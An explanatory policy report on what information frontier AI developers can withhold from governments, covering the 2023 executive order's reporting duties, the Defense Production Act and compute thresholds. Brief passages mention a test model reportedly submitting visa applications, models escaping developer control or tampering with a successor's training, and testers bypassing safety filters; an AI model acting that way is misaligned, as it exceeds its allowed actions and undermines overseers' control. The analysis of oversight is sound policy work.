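# What frontier AI developers can withhold from governments absent mandatory reporting

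## What might a government want to know, and how can it find out?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known and, like most leading developers, are American. Governments want to know what these companies build because a model that is good at writing software can also be good at breaking into it. But officials rarely train such models themselves, and they learn most of what they know from what companies choose to tell them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, found that policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy the most advanced models. They know least about the models that companies use only in-house.

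A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, US officials who want information about a frontier model have depended on developers' goodwill, state law, or a legal demand for that specific information.

### Some terms

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Lawmakers have used this measure to decide which companies a rule covers. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is classed as "large" and has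 additional obligations to the state.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

The training run produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The weights are also easy to carry. Barnett gives a size of about one terabyte for the best models whose weights are public, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company.

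Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Researchers differ on which models count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. The wider definition suits a government better, because a company may use a publicly available model quite differently in its own work. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to start training runs by itself.

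An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training or running models cheaper or better. It can be anything from a trick that fits in a sentence to thousands of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. Such findings increasingly stay unpublished for commercial reasons, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open questions in AI policy.

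### Seven kinds of information

Officials can get their earliest warning from information about training runs and computing power. If a company has just begun a run ten times the size of its last, a stronger model is probably on the way, and the government has some months to prepare. Barnett wants governments to be able to forbid such runs, and argues that they must act before training ends because nobody can prove afterwards that every copy of a model is gone. A reader who doesn't share that aim can still accept the point about timing.

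Once a developer has trained a model, a government will want to know who holds its weights and how securely, because a foreign intelligence service that steals them gets a working copy without doing any of the research.

Safety test results show whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network, and whether the developer's safeguards hold up. A government can read these results, and it can also run tests of its own. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave official testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and that the testers found ways around them, which the companies used to strengthen their safeguards.

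Governments have a harder time learning about unreleased models and their uses than about released ones. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers study it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its weak points, so officials can learn a good deal even if the company says nothing. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Besides whether a model exists, it matters how the company uses it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long their internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They worry that a model with bad aims, or one that an intruder controls, could tamper with the training of its successor.

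Research methods matter to a security official because better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. A rival state short of chips can also make up part of the gap by stealing methods.

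A government might want to know how far AI speeds up a developer's own research, because that determines how much time everyone else has to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track this, including how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether safety work and human oversight are keeping up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

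Finally, a government might want to know about incidents, such as a model causing harm, a model escaping its developer's control, or someone stealing the weights. Officials want to hear about these quickly because the same thing may be about to happen at another company. Some incidents affect the government directly. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cited a State Department spokesman as saying that a model being tested at Anthropic had submitted visa applications.

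Outsiders can see a little of all this without the company's help, though seldom the part an official most needs.

| Kind of information | A question an official might have | What outsiders can see unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs and computing power | How big is the run now under way? | Large data centres, but not the work inside them |
| Model weights | Who can copy them, and what would stop a thief? | Nothing, until a leak |
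| Safety test results | Can the model help someone build a weapon? | Published results, and outsiders' own tests of released models |
| Unreleased models and their uses | Is there a stronger model in-house, and what can it touch? | Almost nothing |
| Research methods | Could a rival get the same result with fewer chips? | Some methods, by studying a released model; others leave no trace |
| How far AI speeds up research | How soon will the next model arrive? | Release dates and public test scores, after the fact |
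| Incidents | What happened, and could it happen elsewhere? | Cases where an outsider notices and speaks up |

### Three routes

The company can volunteer the information, which is the route federal policy now prefers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, required agencies to design a voluntary framework for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order also bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Testing agreements between developers and government institutes are voluntary too, so both arrangements depend on a company's willingness to take part. Three weeks after the order, *US government reportedly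 urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) described officials still asking Meta, one of the largest developers, to participate. Companies have not necessarily made matching commitments of their own, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of company commitments, lists "no information found" for Anthropic on serious-incident reporting frameworks.

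A standing reporting duty removes a developer's choice over whether to disclose. California law gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The advantage of such a duty is that the agency doesn't have to suspect a problem before it receives the information. Some developers support the principle. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), for example, proposed obliging companies to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. The drawback is that lawmakers have to decide in advance what developers must report. In California's definition of a critical safety incident, the clause on stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or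 bodily injury. It therefore doesn't cover a quiet theft that hurts nobody, which is the kind a spy would prefer.

Finally, an official can use compulsory process, a legal demand for particular information that a court can enforce, such as a subpoena. This can produce more detailed material than any routine report, including internal emails and raw test logs, but it works badly when the official doesn't know what to ask for.

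Suppose a company called Larkspur sells a model called L4. An official hears that L4 helped somebody break into a bank, and she subpoenas every safety test of L4. Larkspur hands them all over. She doesn't know that Larkspur has also finished a much stronger model, L5, which it has never released but uses to run most of its experiments. Because her subpoena doesn't mention L5, Larkspur has complied without lying or revealing that L5 exists, and her file on the company looks complete.

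She could have demanded the tests of every model Larkspur has, but a demand that broad invites a dispute over whether it is reasonable, and a complaint about L4 does little to justify it. Kwon and Casper describe the general problem as circular: officials can compel details "only if they already know what to request and from whom". Knowing whom to ask seems the lesser worry at the frontier, where the companies are few and famous, and New York's state law requires large developers to register anyway. The serious problem is knowing what to request, since a register of companies doesn't list their models.

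In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it at once. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This instruction is hard to place among these routes. It sounds like a standing rule, but whether it works as one depends on what the government can lawfully do to a company that stays silent.

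### How information goes missing

A developer can refuse to submit a model for testing. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly set to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's government body for testing advanced models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says the White House had asked both companies to wait while it took steps to secure American systems. Although the White House asked only for a delay, a delay can have much the same effect as a refusal, because test results that arrive after a release cannot change the decision to release.

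A developer can hand over a document with parts redacted. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. California's law has a similar safeguard for the documents it requires developers to publish. Developers may redact trade secrets, among other things, but must describe and justify any redaction as far as the reason for it allows, so readers know that something is missing. They must also keep the full text for five years.

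A narrow answer gives no such hint. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers with a poor idea of how close the estimate was to two.

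Developers have ordinary reasons for withholding information. A shift in computing power can tip off competitors to a new training run, and a description of safeguards can help an attacker get past them. These are mostly reasons not to publish, and Charnock and colleagues think confidential reports to regulators would address them. They are largely right, with two exceptions. A secret short enough to state in a sentence becomes less safe with each person who learns it, including civil servants. Some facts are also awkward for developers because a regulator might act on them, and Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting does not remove this risk.

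Often a developer needs no reason to withhold information, because nobody asks for it. This is the easiest way to withhold something and the hardest to detect, since it leaves no refusal or redaction on record. Kwon and Casper consider a 2025 federal bill that would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They conclude that even under the bill, a company could run a highly capable model in-house for years without taking part, and the government would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

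## What did the 2023 executive order require developers to report?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and the federal government sought information from AI developers under it until January 2025. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring information from private companies within 90 days. The wording is short but fairly precise (Federal Register, 2023).

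### Who had to report

The order placed duties on developers of certain AI models and on owners of very large computers.

The order's reporting requirements applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. "Dual-use" means that people could use it for seriously harmful purposes as well as ordinary ones. Under the order's definition, the model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (individual weights) and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

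The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model counted if it was capable of these things, even if safeguards made the version that customers used refuse to do them.

Companies could dispute whether a model was easy to turn into a dangerous one, so the order also set a threshold for training compute. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The law firm Covington (2023) told clients that the requirements might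 not apply to most AI systems.

The order's drafting had a small flaw. Companies had to report "ongoing or planned" training, but the provisional threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could have argued that its first run of that size fell outside the order until it finished. The argument is weak, since it would make the words about planned activity almost useless, but a government that wants early warning would be better served by wording that rules it out.

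The duty on owners of computing clusters was wider in that it applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" had to report it, including a cloud company that had never trained a model. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

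The order's cluster threshold covered roughly those machines that could complete a reportable training run within a month. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs get much less than the theoretical maximum out of their chips. At 40 per cent, the same run would take about 29 days.

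### What they had to report

Developers had to supply the following "on an ongoing basis", which made this a standing reporting duty and not a single request:

- Any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- Who owned and who possessed the model weights, and what the company was doing to protect them.
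- How the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards that improved the results.

Cluster owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had.

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers would. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance on these tests. Until that guidance arrived, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether the model could make biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use; discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them; use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; or copy or spread itself.

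Before the guidance existed, section 4.2 required developers to report the results of tests that "the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. Covington summarised the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting, which is a generous reading of the section, at least for that period.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers, rather than developers, to report any foreign person who used the providers' computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. This part relied on a separate national emergency over cyberattacks.

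### The power behind the order

A president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but needs authority from Congress to impose a duty on a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry to meet national defence needs. The Act is best known for letting the government require suppliers to fill its contracts before other orders. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, covers information gathering.

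Section 705 gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. This includes requiring companies to file reports and keep records, inspecting their books, premises and property, and taking sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress confirmed that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

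Before the government uses the power, Congress requires that a competent authority define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that the government make sure no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A company can keep its original documents where they are by supplying a certified copy. Anyone who receives a subpoena has a right to a lawyer.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully failing to do what section 705 requires is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny for a frontier developer, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. Prison or a court order is a more serious threat to the executive who decides not to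 answer. But to prove that the failure was willful, prosecutors would have to show more than carelessness.

In return, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it has supplied unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. So a developer could be fairly sure, though not certain, that its reports would not reach a competitor through a careless official.

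### Did the Act stretch this far?

The Act is meant to ensure that industry can supply what the country needs for its defence, and section 705 allows demands for information only in service of the Act. A sceptic would say that test results from a commercial chatbot have little to do with supply. Asking whether a model can copy itself is a way to find out whether a product is dangerous, and Congress never gave the Commerce Department general responsibility for checking that. The country was also not at war in 2023 and had no obvious shortage of AI. The sceptic could add that a "study" of an industry should end, whereas the order demanded information indefinitely.

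The part about war is weak. Section 705 doesn't require a war or a declared emergency, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and energy production as well as military programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending bill that would let presidents use the contract-priority power only in a declared emergency or disaster. There would be little point in adding that condition if the Act already had it. Recent presidents have also used the Act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals, which makes AI look less unusual. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that this shift in use raises questions for Congress about the Act's scope.

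The complaint about indefinite reporting is also weak, because section 705 expressly allows the president to require reports by regulation.

The argument from purpose is better, and the Bureau of Industry and Security answered it at length in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau pointed out that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. More capable models could improve all of these products, so the defence industry would need access to them to stay competitive. The bureau reasoned that the government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. It also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where an accident can kill people, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable or manipulate them. Adversaries might also use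 similar models to develop weapons, and officials could not decide what defences to invest in without knowing what the models could do.

This reasoning justifies some items better than others. How many developers exist, where the clusters are and who guards the weights are ordinary questions about an industry on which the military expects to depend. Reliability tests are also easy to defend, since the Pentagon might buy the product. Results on biological weapons need a longer argument: the model might help a terrorist, the country might then need new countermeasures, and the defence industry might have to produce them. Each step is plausible, and the statute lets the president judge what is necessary or appropriate, so a court might well have accepted the argument. Still, a developer who wanted to challenge the reporting rules would have started with this one. None did so in court before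 the order was revoked, so the question remains open.

### One survey and a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. This was the first time the federal government had used the order to demand information from AI developers.

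The order required continuous reporting, but a survey covers only one moment. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule requiring companies above the thresholds to report every quarter what they had done in that quarter and what they planned to do in the following six months. This would have settled the question about unfinished runs. Companies that had answered the survey in full would only have had to report additions and changes.

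Before it could stop reporting, a company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would have taken almost two years. This requirement would have kept developers in the reporting system between large training runs.

After filing a quarterly report, companies would also have to answer the bureau's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe. They would have 30 days to answer the main set and seven days to answer any request for clarification. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, so its staff could have read the answers properly and followed up.

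The proposal also added a fourth category to training, weights and red-team results: other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The bureau attributed all four to section 4.2(a)(i) of the executive order, but that section contains only the first three. The addition would have let officials ask about things that nobody had thought of in 2023, but a reluctant company could easily have objected that the section did not include it. The bureau could have replied that section 705 itself was broad enough, but it could not have cited the order as requiring the request.

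The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. Donald Trump won the presidential election the following month. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November.

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that it rescinded Biden's order. The bureau had not issued a final rule by then, so no company ever had to send it a quarterly report. In practice, the reporting system consisted of the January 2024 survey and a draft rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect information but left section 705 in place, because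 a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

### Could a president bring the reporting back?

Section 705 is in force today but may soon expire. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and for the past year Congress has renewed it a few months at a time. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that it lapsed from October to November. A law passed in November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence policy act then extended it to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap spending law replaced that date with 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

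That deadline is now days away. Cohen (2026) reported on 7 December in *BGOV Budget*, a Bloomberg Government newsletter, that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal on government funding. Representative Salud Carbajal had told a defence conference that weekend that bills on funding and on military policy would probably come out on the Monday. Congress has extended the Act through both kinds of bill before. The pending bill that the Congressional Research Service describes would renew the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of August it had no counterpart in the Senate.

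If Congress misses the deadline, it is unclear whether the power in section 705 would lapse. The section isn't among the few provisions of the Act that are exempt from expiry. Yet its first sentence lets the president obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would be meaningless if the section expired with the rest of the Act, and courts dislike readings that leave part of a statute with no effect. The better view is that the power would survive until December 2028.

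But a developer would have a decent argument against this. Even in those two years, the government could demand information only to administer or enforce the Act, and most of the Act would have expired. During last year's lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A study of whether industry can support the national defence is harder to justify when the government can no longer use many of the powers the study would inform. Officials could investigate old violations without much trouble, because the Act preserves legal proceedings over conduct before it ended, but a new reporting programme for AI developers would probably end up in court.

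While the Act is in force, a president could restore the reporting by order, without a new law, and could use the 2023 order as a template. The Congressional Research Service treats the delegation of powers in Executive Order 13603 as current, so the Commerce Department could probably send out another survey without a new presidential order. A standing duty to report would take longer if the department repeated its 2024 rulemaking, which was still only a proposal almost fifteen months after Biden signed the 2023 order.

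Trump's own AI policy doesn't legally rule out a reporting requirement. The voluntary framework in his June 2026 order can't be used as a basis for licensing or preclearance (government permission before release), but a duty to report is neither. Trump also doesn't object to the Defense Production Act itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that he used it on 22 October to expand oil production and refining. He hasn't used it to make AI developers report, apparently because of policy rather than a lack of legal power.

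If the reporting duty were revived, developers could raise an objection that barely existed in 2023. Section 705 requires the government to check first whether another agency already has the data. Developers now voluntarily give some test results to federal officials, and California requires large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to a state office. A developer could therefore argue that the federal government should use what it has or ask California for the rest. The objection would probably fail for most of the 2023 list, because risk summaries don't show where the computing clusters are or how large the next training run will be. It would be stronger against a demand for test results that the developer had already handed over.

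## What would those reports have revealed, and what would they have missed?

If the Commerce Department had put its reporting rule into force in the summer of 2024 and Trump had kept it, officials would have learned of the largest training runs of 2025 months before the public did. But they would probably have received no report on some of that year's best models, because developers trained them with fewer than 10^26 operations.

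### Counting the operations

Before starting a training run, a developer can work out how many operations it will take. *Estimation*, the methods guide of the nonprofit Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text the model reads in training). Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

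A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 500 billion × 34 trillion = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which puts it just over the threshold. Many large models use only part of their network for each token, and for those Epoch counts only the active part.

Outsiders rarely have these numbers any more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems.

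The other method is to count the chips and multiply their number by each chip's top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the run achieves, typically 30 to 50 per cent. The 29 days given earlier for a cluster at the order's threshold come from this calculation, with a share of 40 per cent.

Such a cluster has roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which was enormous for 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If a single training run could use the whole site at 40 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

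When outsiders know neither the size of a model nor the number of chips used to train it, they can estimate its training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI tried this on models whose training compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to draw a trend, but not to decide whether a particular model falls under a law.

### Which models passed 10^26?

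xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. By July 2025 there were two more.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | How sure is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision; still over the threshold if it is three times too high |
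| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Rests on vague company statements; over the threshold unless it is five times too high |

The two Grok models almost certainly passed the threshold, but Claude Opus 4 could be on either side of it. Epoch's "speculative" estimates can generally be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, although its range for this model is much narrower. Even Grok 4 is hard to measure from outside. Stanford HAI estimated that training it emitted about 73,000 tons of carbon dioxide, while Epoch AI estimated about 154,000.

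OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, is a harder case. Epoch's mid-2025 list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used $200 million as a rough cost for the main part of its training. At the price per operation that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but OpenAI trained earlier and probably paid more. Outsiders can't determine whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold, which OpenAI could have reported in one line of a form.

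Companies sometimes volunteer this information. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a note whose author had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger.

For the leading models of 2026, the public evidence is thinner still. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though someone has very likely exceeded it since. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its count excludes undisclosed models, which are the ones a reporting duty would have helped with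 most.

### When would officials have heard?

The dates below are based on the assumptions that each quarterly report, which included plans for the next six months, arrived about two weeks after the quarter ended, and that training began 100 days before the announcement. The second assumption is cautious, because a longer run would have meant earlier notice. Stanford HAI says leading models have trained for more than 100 days, and companies also need time for testing.

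The table includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but decided not to make generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Its training probably used more than 10^26 operations, given Anthropic's spending at the time.

| Model | Training under way by | Report of the plan | First report of the training itself | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | Early November 2024 | Mid-October 2024 | Mid-January 2025 | February 2025 |
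| Grok 4 | About 1 April 2025 | Mid-January 2025 | Mid-April or mid-July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late December 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | April 2026 |

The duty to report plans would have given officials four to six months' notice of each model. Without it, they would have heard about Mythos Preview a little under three months before its announcement, and about Grok-3 only a month before its release. If xAI started training Grok 4 in the first days of April, they would have received the first report of the training run several days after the model launched.

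Reports of planned training runs would have revealed little, though. In October 2024 xAI could have told the government how large a run it intended, but not whether the resulting model could help someone make a weapon. Test results come after training, and the reporting timetable was too slow to ensure that officials saw them before release. If officials had read xAI's January 2025 report and sent questions about Grok-3 the same day, xAI would have had 30 days to answer, until mid-February, when the model came out.

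The pace of releases has since made this worse. Between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, four OpenAI models each set a new high on Epoch AI's capability index. A single quarterly report would sometimes have covered two of them.

### What else would officials have had?

The number of operations used in a training run would have been the least useful part of a company's report, because outsiders can estimate how large a run was. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024), a trade-press account of the proposal, lists cybersecurity measures and red-teaming results alongside development activities. Those would have covered things outsiders can't estimate, such as how many employees are able to copy the weights, or what the company's testers found before it added safeguards.

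Officials could also have asked companies about what they reported. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a rule under which a company's notice would have prompted questions from the bureau, so the threshold mostly determined which companies would be questioned. An official who knew in October 2024 that xAI planned a run of more than 10^26 operations could have asked which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what result would make it delay the release. Those answers seem more useful than knowing whether the final count was 3 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26.

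The cluster reports would have added less than one might expect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, which suggests how little is public. But few clusters had 100,000 H100s in early 2025, so the reports would have given exact figures for a handful of the largest clusters, which are also the hardest to hide, and nothing about the rest. The order also counted only the machines in a single data centre, and developers can spread a training run across several.

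### What would the scheme have missed?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and very likely took less compute to train. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems at length. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance, though it calls the figure rough and based on limited data.

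If that is roughly right, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using about 2 × 10^25, and would have no duty to report the smaller model. If Epoch's lower figure for GPT-4.5 is correct, GPT-5 was also under the threshold, so OpenAI could have released its flagship model without reporting it to the government.

GPT-5 was not unusual in this. Epoch noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP based on its estimate for GPT-4. So the scheme would have covered both of xAI's very large models but missed most of the leading models.

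Smaller models have also improved. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Even if its developers had trained its 32 billion parameters on all 34 trillion tokens of the earlier example, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the threshold.

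Close to the threshold, a lot depends on what counts as training. A developer that stopped the earlier example at 33 trillion tokens would finish pre-training at 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. It could then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. This stage used to be too small to matter, but TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that xAI had used as much compute on it as on pre-training. Grok 4 would have been over the threshold on either stage alone. A smaller model might be over only if both stages count, and its developer could argue that the operations used to produce attempts count as running the model rather than training it. The argument isn't very good, but a company with a reason to stay under 10^26 would make it.

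Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, raises a similar question. Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. For reporting, it matters who owns the larger model. If a company distils a model it has already reported, officials know about that model and can ask about any smaller ones trained on it, but a company that distils someone else's model might never have had to report anything.

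Most of a frontier developer's computing doesn't go into final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The order covered activity to "develop" a reportable model as well as to train it, so developers might have had to report some of those experiments, but not research that led to no such model.

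These experiments can be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A million of them, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete about fifty GPT-4-sized training runs in a month. Each run would use about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute, so none would be reportable.

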